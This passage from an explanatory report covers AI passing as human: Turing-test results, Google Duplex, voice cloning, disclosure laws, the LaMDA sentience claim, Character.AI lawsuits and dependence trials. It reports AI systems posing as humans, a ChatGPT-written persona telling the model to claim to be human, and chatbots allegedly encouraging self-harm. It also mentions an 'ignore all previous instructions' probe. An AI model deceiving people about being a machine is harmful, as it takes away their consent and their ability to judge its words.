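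In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen removed this problem by giving each judge one person and one program at the same time. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. The judge typed to both on a split screen for up to five minutes and then had to pick the human. A judge who could not tell the difference would pick the program half the time.

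Some of the language models received only brief instructions, which told them to convince the judge that they were human and gave some background about the game. Others were also told to act as a particular kind of person, an introverted young adult who knew internet culture and used slang. Over 1,023 games, judges took the programs for the human at these rates:

| Program | Instructions | Judged to be the human |
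|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Brief | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Brief | 36% |
| ELIZA | Its 1960s rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Brief | 21% |

The 73 per cent for GPT-4.5 means that judges found it more convincing than the real people it competed with. This can happen because judges can only compare each partner with their idea of how people talk, and plenty of real people do not fit it. ELIZA's result also depended on what judges expected. Several picked it because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, which is nearly the opposite of the ELIZA effect, in which people read human understanding into a program's replies.

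The judges were not very demanding. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Those who typed nonsense, or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, were right more often, but few tried it. Jones and Bergen had also chosen the persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models, so their result shows what a well-prepared program can do and does not measure how human an ordinary chatbot seems.

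More time did not help the judges. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added a second experiment with 396 games of 15 minutes each. With the persona, GPT-5 was taken for the human in 59 per cent of its games and Llama 3.1 in 56 per cent. ELIZA's rate fell to 17 per cent.

A model's writing can fool people and still carry clear traces of its origin. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed more than 3,800 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a model. People could tell them apart better than chance, though they did worse with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. A simple statistical program that looked at features such as length, typing errors and punctuation did far better, and was right 98 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and 93 per cent for GPT-5.

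Speech was harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged recorded conversations were right about 73 per cent of the time.

Google had no results like these when it was deciding what to do with Meena. In 2020, the worry that people would mistake a chatbot for a human was mostly a forecast, and it proved right for text. The forecast that better text prediction would be enough to make a chatbot seem human holds up less well. GPT-4.5 predicted text far better than Meena, yet with brief instructions it lost to real people nearly two times in three. Much of the difference came from the person who wrote its instructions. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concluded that the models could appear human but were not as good at working out how to do so.

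Newer models may need less help. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish and expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest the instructions, rather than writing a persona themselves. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be well above chance, perhaps as high as two in three. In 23 exchanges, judges took colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human, and they were right in only 2. The instructions ChatGPT wrote called for everyday expressions and small hesitations, and had the model say it was human if anyone asked.

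## Machines mistaken for people: Google Duplex, copied voices and the duty to disclose

In May 2018 Google played recordings of a program called Duplex phoning real businesses to make bookings. Duplex sounded much like a person and never mentioned that it was a machine. Unlike a judge in a Turing test, a receptionist who answers the phone at a hair salon has no warning that the caller may be a program.

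### A program that said "um"

Google presented Duplex at its annual developer conference as a future part of the Google Assistant, its voice-operated helper. A user would ask the Assistant to book a haircut for Tuesday morning, and Duplex would call the salon in the background. Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained in *Google Duplex* that the program could manage only a few narrow tasks, such as booking a table or asking about holiday opening hours, and could not hold a general conversation.

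During a call, Duplex used speech recognition software to turn the other person's words into text. A neural network, which Google had trained on anonymized phone conversations, chose a reply based on the text, the sound of the voice, the conversation so far and the details of the errand. The context mattered because "OK for 4" can mean four people or four o'clock. Another program read the reply aloud. If a booking was too complicated, Duplex alerted a human operator, who could finish the job.

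The engineers took particular care with the timing of replies. People expect an immediate answer to "hello?", so Duplex sometimes skipped its main network and used a cruder method that could reply within a tenth of a second. They found that a slower reply felt more natural after a very complex sentence.

Google also added hesitations, such as "hmm" and "uh", to Duplex's speech. These covered the joins between mismatched fragments of speech and filled pauses while the program was still working. In Google's user studies, conversations with hesitations sounded more familiar and natural. Google later said it had added them because earlier tests failed, not to trick people, according to Silicon UK's *Google's Duplex Now Identifies Itself As A Robot*. That is plausible, since silence on the phone makes people wonder whether the line has gone dead. But "one moment, please" would also have filled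 the silence, without making the machine sound like a person thinking.

### Google's promise

The audience at the conference cheered, but many critics objected that Duplex was deceiving the people it called. Leviathan and Matias had written that transparency was a key part of a good experience, and that Google wanted "to be clear about the intent of the call". But a restaurant can know the purpose of a call without knowing that the caller is a program.

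Within three days, Google went further, and a spokesman said the company was designing Duplex "with disclosure built-in" and would make sure it was "appropriately identified" (The Irish News, *Google's AI phone calling software will not pretend to be human*, 2018). Google had not explained how this would work when BuzzFeed News covered the promise in *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*. In *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, Meyer (2018) complained that the company was late to recognize the problem. Later that year, Google showed journalists a version that identified itself immediately and said it was recording the call.

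After making the promise, Google changed how Duplex would introduce itself and carried on with the release. The NZ Herald reported that the company still described Duplex as an "experiment" that a limited number of users would try that summer.

### Arguments for and against disclosure

The case for disclosure starts with consent. A person who asks Duplex to book a table has chosen to use a machine, but the waiter who answers has not. The waiter might object to being recorded or to helping a large company test its product, and even someone with no objection may want the chance to decide.

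To judge what a caller says, people also need to know whether it is a person or a program. If a caller tells a restaurant, "We had a lovely evening with you last year," the waiter will assume that the caller remembers it. A program can say the same thing when no such evening took place. *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a European Commission page explaining the EU's disclosure rules, makes a similar argument that people who know they are dealing with AI can decide how far to trust it. Even with a harmless booking, a waiter who knew that the caller was a program might repeat the date and time more carefully.

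Undisclosed machines can also harm people who never speak to them. If programs regularly pass for customers, staff have reason to suspect that real customers are machines, especially those who sound unusual. Someone who speaks through a synthesizer because of a disability might have to prove they are human before booking a dental appointment.

Disclosure could make an honest service less useful. Many people hang up on automated calls because they expect a sales pitch. If half the restaurants hung up on Duplex, it would be of little use to anyone, including the people Google hoped to help, such as deaf users and those who do not speak the local language. Still, if a service works only because the people it calls do not know it is a machine, they have good reason to complain. Disclosure might also make speech recognition easier, since Leviathan and Matias noted that people speak more slowly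 and clearly to machines.

A further objection is that people ignore labels. Anyone who has clicked through a hundred cookie notices can click through one about AI.

Disclosure rules are weakest against people who mean to deceive. A fraudster who phones a woman in her grandson's voice will not tell her the voice is synthetic. A rule that honest companies obey could even help him, because people may come to assume that any caller who makes no announcement is human. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* noted that the US Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February 2024. The ban lets the authorities punish some of these callers, but it does not warn the woman when she picks up the phone. To protect her, a firm would have to keep its voice-copying tool away from the fraudster or build in a way to detect the tool's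 output.

### Voices that firms would not release

Duplex could pass for a stranger. Within five years, several companies had models that could pass for someone the listener knew.

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains how one of these models works. OpenAI trained Voice Engine on recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make for a given text. To copy a voice, the model needs a 15-second sample and the words to say. It starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result closely matches how that speaker would say those words. Nobody has to fine-tune the model on the speaker first, so a short clip from a public video could be enough.

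In June 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced Voicebox, a model that needed only a two-second sample to copy a voice. Meta published recordings of the results but withheld the model and its code because of "the potential risks of misuse". The Independent observed that Meta did not name any specific harm. The Stack contrasted that decision to withhold the model with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's stated commitment to open-source AI. Meta had released its LLaMA language models for non-commercial research four months earlier.

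Microsoft had already withheld its own voice-copying model, VALL-E, for similar reasons, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). In 2024 it announced VALL-E 2 and withheld that too. Microsoft was more specific than Meta about the dangers. TechSpot reported its warning that someone could use the model to impersonate a particular person or fool a voice-identification system. Microsoft said the copies had reached human quality but acknowledged that this result came from just two collections of recorded speech. It thought the model might one day help people who had lost their speech to illness. In July 2026 Microsoft still described VALL-E 2 as purely a research project, with no plans to put it into a product or give the public access.

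OpenAI withheld only Voice Engine's ability to copy a voice of the customer's choice, which is less than its announcement might suggest. It developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and used it for ChatGPT's voices from September 2023. Two months later it let developers use six preset voices made from recordings of professional actors.

BGR, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI had planned to open Voice Engine, its voice-copying system, to 100 developers on 7 March 2024 and had already set prices, but postponed the launch. On 29 March it announced a small test with selected partners instead. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) gave the risk of misuse as the reason, and said it was especially pressing in an election year. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not let individual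 users create copies of their own voices. OpenAI added a hidden watermark to trace recordings back to the model, and monitored how partners used the system. It also urged banks to stop using voices to verify customers' identities, whether or not it ever released Voice Engine widely.

### Whether withholding delayed anything

OpenAI did delay its own product. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to what OpenAI now called Custom Voices, but still only for eligible customers. In October 2026, OpenAI still let only eligible customers copy voices from recordings. The customer must supply a sample of the voice and a second recording in which the same person reads a fixed statement of consent. OpenAI rejects the request if the speaker departs from the script or the voices do not match. This makes it harder to copy someone's voice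 from an old interview, although a fraudster might try to use another company's software to read the statement in the victim's voice.

Any developer using OpenAI's API can now create a voice from a written description, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice". This does not require anyone's consent, because the voice is not made from a recording of a person. OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a named person.

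In March 2024 the wider public could already get voice copying from two smaller companies, ElevenLabs and Podcastle, without waiting for OpenAI, according to techyes' *OpenAI's voice cloning AI model only needs a 15-second sample to work*. By 2026 xAI let users of its website make up to 30 custom voices for free and use them immediately, but only business customers on its Enterprise plan could automate voice creation through its API.

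So the large firms delayed access to their own models but not to voice copying in general. The delay may still have helped, because a free feature in ChatGPT would have reached many people who would never have looked for a specialist service, and some of them might have misused it on a whim. But a determined fraudster could go elsewhere. The effect on fraud is very hard to measure, because nobody knows how many of the people OpenAI would have turned away used another service instead.

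### California: a ban on certain lies

California passed Senate Bill 1001 in 2018, the year of the Duplex demonstration, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. The law prohibits using a bot online to make someone in California think they are dealing with a person, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the message so that they will buy or sell something or vote a certain way. The bot's user is not liable if they clearly disclose that it is a bot.

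The law places a duty on the person who uses the bot but none on the social network or website where the bot appears. It defines a bot as an automated online account that produces all or nearly all of its posts or actions without a person.

These conditions exclude many cases. Duplex made telephone calls and had no online account. Even if a court stretched the definition to cover it, Duplex was asking for a table that somebody really wanted, so it did not deceive the restaurant about the content of the call. The law also does not cover a bot that befriends a lonely man under a human name but never tries to sell him anything or win his vote.

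### The European Union: a duty on whoever builds the system

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure whether or not anyone intends to deceive. It applies when an AI system is meant for a genuine two-way exchange and communicates directly with a person, including a person at work. The provider, the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, must build it so that people learn from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI. A company outside the EU has the same duty if it offers the system in the EU or if people there use its output.

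A call from Duplex to a restaurant in Paris would meet these conditions, and Google would have to make sure the waiter knew that the caller was an AI system. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, summarizes the guidelines the Commission published in July 2026. Under those guidelines, an announcement such as "I am an AI-powered assistant" is suitable for a voice system, but "I am a digital assistant" is too vague. A company cannot put the notice in its terms of use, and if someone asks whether the system is AI, it has to say so clearly.

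Under the Act, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, providers need not give notice where the use of AI would be "obvious" to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". AKOS gives a plainly robotic voice as one example. A firm could therefore satisfy the rule by making its product sound less human. The Act also exempts some systems that the police and other authorities use to detect or investigate crime.

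Article 50 contains separate duties for copied voices. The provider of a system that generates speech must mark its output so that software can detect it. A business that publishes a deepfake, meaning a realistic imitation of an existing person, place or event, must label it in a way people can see or hear without special tools. Someone who makes a deepfake privately and posts it on social media does not have to label it, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone who regularly makes money this way counts as professional, so a career fraudster arguably has a legal duty to label the fake, though that duty is unlikely to have much effect.

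The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The EU delayed other parts of the Act that summer, including its rules for high-risk systems, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that it did not change the substance of the disclosure duties. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That grace period has just ended. National authorities handle most enforcement, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

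### China: a duty aimed at emotional attachment

China's rules on human-like interactive services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services, such as companion chatbots, that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI, not a human being.

The rules exclude customer service, work assistants and educational services that do not involve continuing emotional interaction, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains. A program like Duplex would therefore fall outside them, however human it sounded. In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025) set out a wider rule on labelling synthetic content. It covers text, sound, images and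 video, and requires some services to add labels that users can readily notice to the content itself or to the screen where they interact with it.

The regulator first proposed that users of human-like services should receive a notice about AI when they logged in and again every two hours, according to Scientific American's *China's Plans for Humanlike AI*. The final rules, which the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), instead require a reminder to watch the time for every two hours of continuous use. Providers must repeat that the conversation comes from AI, in a pop-up window or something equally noticeable, when a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction.

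The fines are small by European standards: 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about 1,500 to 15,000 US dollars) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. But the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which would worry the maker of a successful companion app far more. App stores must check that an app has completed the required safety assessments and filings before listing it.

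## Users who see a mind in the text

The disclosure laws in California and the EU do little for someone who knows that a chatbot is a program but comes to feel that it understands or cares. Weizenbaum thought he saw this in users of ELIZA. Language models made it a bigger problem because they could keep up a sympathetic conversation for hours, on almost any subject.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" argument

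The best-known explanation for this comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru helped lead Google's research on AI ethics until a dispute over the paper ended her employment there. Much of the paper covers other problems with large models, including biased training data, but a few pages discuss how people read the models' output.

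Language pairs forms with meanings. The form of "the kettle is boiling" is a row of letters, while its meaning is about a kettle. A language model trains on text alone, so it gets only the forms. Bender and colleagues conclude that it can learn which words tend to follow which, but not what any of them mean. Models were scoring well on tests of understanding at the time, but other researchers had shown that the models were using accidental clues in the questions.

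People look for meaning in everything they hear. If a guest says "It's cold in here", the host will probably work out what the guest wants and shut the window. Readers do the same with authors they have never met, roughly picturing who wrote the words and why. Bender and colleagues argue that readers do this with a machine's text too. If a chatbot writes "It's cold in here", they imagine somebody who feels cold. The program has only joined pieces of language according to their probabilities, which is why Bender and colleagues called it a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance).

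Readers who imagine a speaker behind a text also tend to trust that speaker. When a pharmacist says two medicines are safe to take together, the customer believes her partly because she could lose her licence if she were wrong. A model can produce the same sentence in the same confident tone with nobody answerable for it. Fluent writing can also hide mistakes. Bender and colleagues cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after software translated his Facebook post, which said "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. A garbled translation might have made the police doubt the software.

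Bender and colleagues ended their paper by warning that programs built to imitate people believably carried a risk of "extreme harms". They wanted researchers to study those harms before anyone built more such programs.

### Whether it matters if models understand

Many researchers reject the claim that language models understand nothing. One argument is that people write about the world, so a program that predicts their writing well may have to learn something about the world. For example, a model trained only on written records of chess games will predict legal moves much better if it tracks where the pieces are. Kenneth Li and colleagues found similar tracking in 2022 in a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. The model's internal numbers contained a record of the board, and when the researchers altered that record, the predicted moves changed to match.

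This is hard to reconcile with what Bender and colleagues wrote, that a model's text is not grounded in any model of the world. They could answer that keeping track of counters is far from knowing what a kettle is. But many newer models also train on images and on the results of running their own code, so they no longer learn from the form of language alone. The remaining disagreement is partly about what "understanding" means.

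Readers can credit a program with more of a mind than it has, whether or not it understands them. ELIZA understood nothing, yet some people confided in it. A far better program might follow every detail of a man's account of his divorce and still feel nothing for him. He would then be wrong to think it worried about him. A company therefore cannot remove this risk by making its model understand more. Doing so may well increase the risk, because readers will have more evidence of a mind.

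There are good objections to the claim about readers too. People can imagine an intention without being fooled. They cry over characters in novels without believing the characters exist, and chess players say that a program "wants" the centre of the board because this helps them predict its moves. Trust in a program can also be reasonable. Someone who has checked a hundred of its answers and found 98 right has grounds for trusting the next one.

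But that kind of trust depends on being able to check. A user can look up whether two medicines are safe together, but it is much harder to find out whether a chatbot is fond of her, because she has little to go on except its words.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it could feel and was aware of itself. Google had not released LaMDA to the public. Lemoine worked in a group that tested chatbots built on it for hate speech and other toxic behaviour, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. DW's *Google's 'sentient' AI* (2022) reported that he compared LaMDA's ability to think and feel to that of a child of about 7 or 8.

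Lemoine submitted write-ups of nine conversations with LaMDA and argued from its replies that it was sentient. In the conversation he published, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), LaMDA's replies described worries about the future, the nature of its soul, a wish for people to respect it as a person, and a fear of being turned off. In an introduction to the interview, Lemoine and a collaborator wrote only that LaMDA's argument "at least deserves to be examined", which was more cautious than what he told the press.

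Lemoine's conversation with LaMDA is poor evidence that it felt anything. Google had trained LaMDA on what people write, and people write a great deal about their fears and their souls, so it would probably have produced such replies whether or not it had feelings. Lemoine also led it by saying he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and it agreed. A better test would have included another session in which he assumed it was an unfeeling program. If LaMDA had agreed just as warmly, that would have shown that its answers depended more on the questions than on anything it felt.

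Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* pointed out that Lemoine had edited the conversation. He had joined several sessions together and reworded some of his own questions, though he said he never changed LaMDA's replies. He was open about the rewording and marked the edited questions, but the editing makes it harder to judge how far he steered the conversation.

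Google suspended Lemoine on full pay for breaching confidentiality and said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient. Accounts of the breach differ. Lemoine said the suspension followed his publication of the transcripts, according to *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (Prater, 2022). DeepLearning.AI reported that he had hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and had spoken to a member of Congress. Google dismissed him in July, saying he had persistently broken its employment and data security rules.

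In remarks to The Washington Post that ZDNET's *Sentient?* repeated, Bender said that machines could now "mindlessly generate words" but that people had not learned to stop imagining a mind behind them. Lemoine's case fits her theory well. He saw a mind in LaMDA even though he was an engineer whose job was to test the program, and even though LaMDA's first line in the transcript clearly identifies it as an "automatic language model".

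He was also only one of the people at Google who talked to LaMDA, and most of the others did not hire a lawyer for it. His case shows that knowing how a chatbot works does not always stop a user from seeing a mind in it, but one case cannot show how common this is. Fortune (2022) reported that after his dismissal, Lemoine wanted people to know that LaMDA was prejudiced against some races and religions, and said he was not concerned about convincing the public that it was sentient.

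### Character.AI: what families alleged and what courts decided

Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, gave the public something close to what Lemoine had been testing. Its users talk to characters that they or other people have made. About 12 million people used it each month in late 2026, for an average of 120 minutes a day, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026).

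In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had talked for months to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. Garcia alleged in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) that AI developers deliberately gave their systems human qualities to blur the line between fiction and reality, and that the app misrepresented itself as a real person and as a lover. In another case, a family alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and had suggested that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to their limits on his screen time.

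No court decided whether these allegations were true. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, ruled on the defendants' request to throw out Garcia's case, which required her to assume that the alleged facts were true and decide whether they would support a legal claim. She let most of the claims go ahead, including wrongful death, and dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, chatbot maker to face bulk of suit over teen suicide* (2025) reported.

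Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned alleged defects in its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, which the US Constitution would protect.

Eric Goldman, a law professor, criticized both conclusions in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thought strings of words were obviously speech, and he argued that nobody can discuss a chatbot app's defects without discussing the text it produces. His second point is strong for a chatbot's personality, which consists almost entirely of words, but weaker for a missing age check, which a company could add without changing any conversation.

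Garcia alleged that Google employees had warned in 2021 that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. The allegation continues with a quotation about how people interpret language that matches, word for word, a sentence in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper by Bender and colleagues. In the ruling, Conway held that Garcia's allegations could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product.

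That is a lot to infer from such a general warning. Bender and colleagues were writing about language models as a whole, and someone can know that readers over-interpret text without knowing that a particular app is dangerous to children. Goldman pointed out that Conway could not yet consider anything Google or Character.AI had done about the problem since 2021. Evidence of such efforts might have emerged at a later stage of the case.

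Garcia settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026, and the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas (ABC17 News). They did not disclose the terms or admit liability, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. No court has found that a Character.AI chatbot caused a death.

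By then Character.AI had changed its product, announcing in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters and would introduce age checks. Lawyers for the families worried about how it would do this, and about the effect of suddenly cutting off teenagers who had come to depend on the chatbots. Any remedy that comes late has this problem, because the users most at risk may also find it hardest to lose the service.

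Kentucky also sued in January 2026, alleging that the chatbots had "preyed on children". In May, Pennsylvania sued over a chatbot that had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a false licence number. Families have brought similar cases against OpenAI, including one over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible.

### The bankruptcy

Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to a court notice reproduced in the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a business keep running while a court supervises its debts or its sale. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that the chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

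Character.AI faced financial trouble as well as lawsuits. It was losing 8 to 9 million dollars a month, largely because of the cost of computing power and skilled staff, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. That is about 70 cents a month for each of its 12 million users. The company had persuaded people to spend two hours a day with its characters but had not found a way to profit from it.

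On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, had won the auction for the platform with a bid worth over 32 million dollars. About 24.7 million of that is cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney is to pay another 20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The court must still approve the sales and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

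A group of US states has objected to the sale of Character.AI's platform because it includes users' conversations. Infobae reported that in some of these, people wrote about self-harm, eating disorders or thoughts of suicide. The states say the contract does not require the buyer to follow the existing privacy policies after the sale. Character.AI says it is selling a working service to a firm that will run it, not selling data, and that the sale will exclude accounts of users under 18. Even so, people who told a character something they had told nobody else also gave that information to a company, which can go bankrupt and be sold.

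### What controlled trials have found

Lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots make people dependent, because only the worst cases reach court. In March 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues) reported on a trial that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran together. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice, or a voice designed to be emotionally engaging, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones, or anything they liked, which made nine groups.

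The researchers measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5 by asking whether people felt they needed the chatbot and were distressed to be without it. Most did not, and the average score after the first week was 1.45.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up more dependent on it, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores (the regression coefficient was 0.10). They were also lonelier (0.03) and spent less time with other people (−0.05). This does not show that the extra time caused these differences, because the researchers assigned the version and the subject but let people decide how long to talk, and someone having a lonely month may have talked for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not say whether an average user was better or worse off than if they had never taken part.

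The study randomly assigned people to speak to ChatGPT or type to it. For a given amount of use, those who spoke were less dependent than those who typed, and the engaging voice reduced dependence more (−0.11) than the neutral one (−0.07). If sounding human were enough to make people dependent, the engaging voice should have led to the most dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that people who type can imagine whatever personality suits them best, which is close to what Bender and colleagues would expect of readers.

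A later analysis makes the trial's results look more worrying. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared people's preferences for discussing personal problems with a human or an AI before and after the month. Among those who had talked about personal subjects, preference for humans fell by 10.3 per cent and preference for AI rose by 11.6 per cent. Among those who had kept to impersonal subjects, preferences hardly changed.

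Yet the people who discussed personal subjects had scored slightly lower on emotional dependence than those who talked about anything they liked. Both results can be true, because someone may come to prefer telling their troubles to ChatGPT without being upset when it is unavailable. Whether this is harmful depends on whether they stop talking to their friends, which a stated preference indicates only roughly.

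*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence, because the researchers controlled how much the chatbot behaved like a friend. Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, used Meta's Llama 3.1. They found a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponded to seeking a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, or showing an interest in the user. They could then add more or less of it while the model was running:

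h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal numbers at one point in its calculation, v is the direction, and λ is the strength. At λ = 1 the model was very warm, at λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Users could not talk the model out of this tone, though they sometimes can when a developer has only given it written instructions.

They assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned each person a subject, either emotional matters or government policy, and randomized whether the model could draw on that person's earlier conversations. Access to those conversations made little difference. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

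People at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Users of the warm versions still became more attached. They were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, a gap that grew over the month, and they were more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from research on addiction. They classified 23 per cent of all participants as showing it. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 among those who also discussed emotional subjects.

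After a month, the warm versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional health. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05. This counts equally against the hope that a friendly chatbot will relieve loneliness or depression and the fear that a few minutes a day will cause them in most people.

The trial also tested the claim about readers more directly than Lemoine's case could. After a month, users of the warm versions were 11 points more inclined to feel that AI seemed conscious and 5 points more inclined to believe that it was. A single conversation had no effect on belief. Most people still thought AI was not conscious, but a company can strengthen the habit of imagining a mind by changing how the program talks, even if the program understands no more than before.

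This may also explain why the engaging voice had so little effect in the OpenAI trial. OpenAI mainly changed how ChatGPT sounded and how expressive it was, whereas Kirk and colleagues changed whether the model claimed to have feelings and a past. Users may respond more to those claims than to a pleasant voice, but this is only a guess because the two trials differed in many other ways.

In a smaller trial with a proper comparison group, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano had 183 people either talk to a companion chatbot every day for three weeks or play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no effect on average on loneliness or on relationships with other people. People who wanted company saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with others.

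None of these trials closely resembled how people used Character.AI. The average person in the OpenAI trial spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The average Character.AI user spent about two hours a day. The trial participants were also all adults, while the lawsuits mostly concerned teenagers. Small average effects in these trials are compatible with serious harm to a few heavy users.

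### Testing for emotional reliance

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. The test uses difficult conversations in which a user shows signs of becoming attached to the chatbot and withdrawing from other people. For instance, if a woman writes that she has stopped seeing her sister because ChatGPT is a better listener, a good reply would be kind but encourage her to ring her sister. An automated grader checks whether each reply follows OpenAI's rules. An updated version of GPT-5 passed 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the previous version.

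A test like this is quick enough to run before every release, and would catch a chatbot that told users it was their only true friend. But it grades individual replies, and the trials suggest that attachment builds over weeks of conversations that may each look harmless. Kirk and colleagues found no effect of a single conversation on participants' wish for AI companionship a month later. They also warn that companies train models on users' reactions to single conversations, where a warm manner is most appealing. This training may therefore push models towards behaviour that people soon tire of but find hard to give up.

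Companies that do not sell companions have the same problem. In Kirk and colleagues' survey before their trial, 33 per cent of the British adults had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, most of them through a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues argue that many people start with a practical request, such as help with a tense email to a colleague, and end up talking about how they feel. They want chatbots to notify users when this happens, and regulators to make the large companies publish independent audits of whether heavy users lose touch with other people.

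A company could also run a month-long trial before releasing a model. OpenAI and MIT showed in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) that this was practical, at a cost of $100 per participant. But the model they tested, GPT-4o, had been on the market since May 2024, ten months before they published their results.

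## GPT-2: fear of mass-produced deception, and release in stages

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it worried that people might come across the model's writing in a news story, a review or an email and think a person had written it. Unlike users of a companion chatbot, these readers would not have chosen to deal with a machine. OpenAI published only the smallest version at first, and did not publish the largest until November.

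### What OpenAI feared

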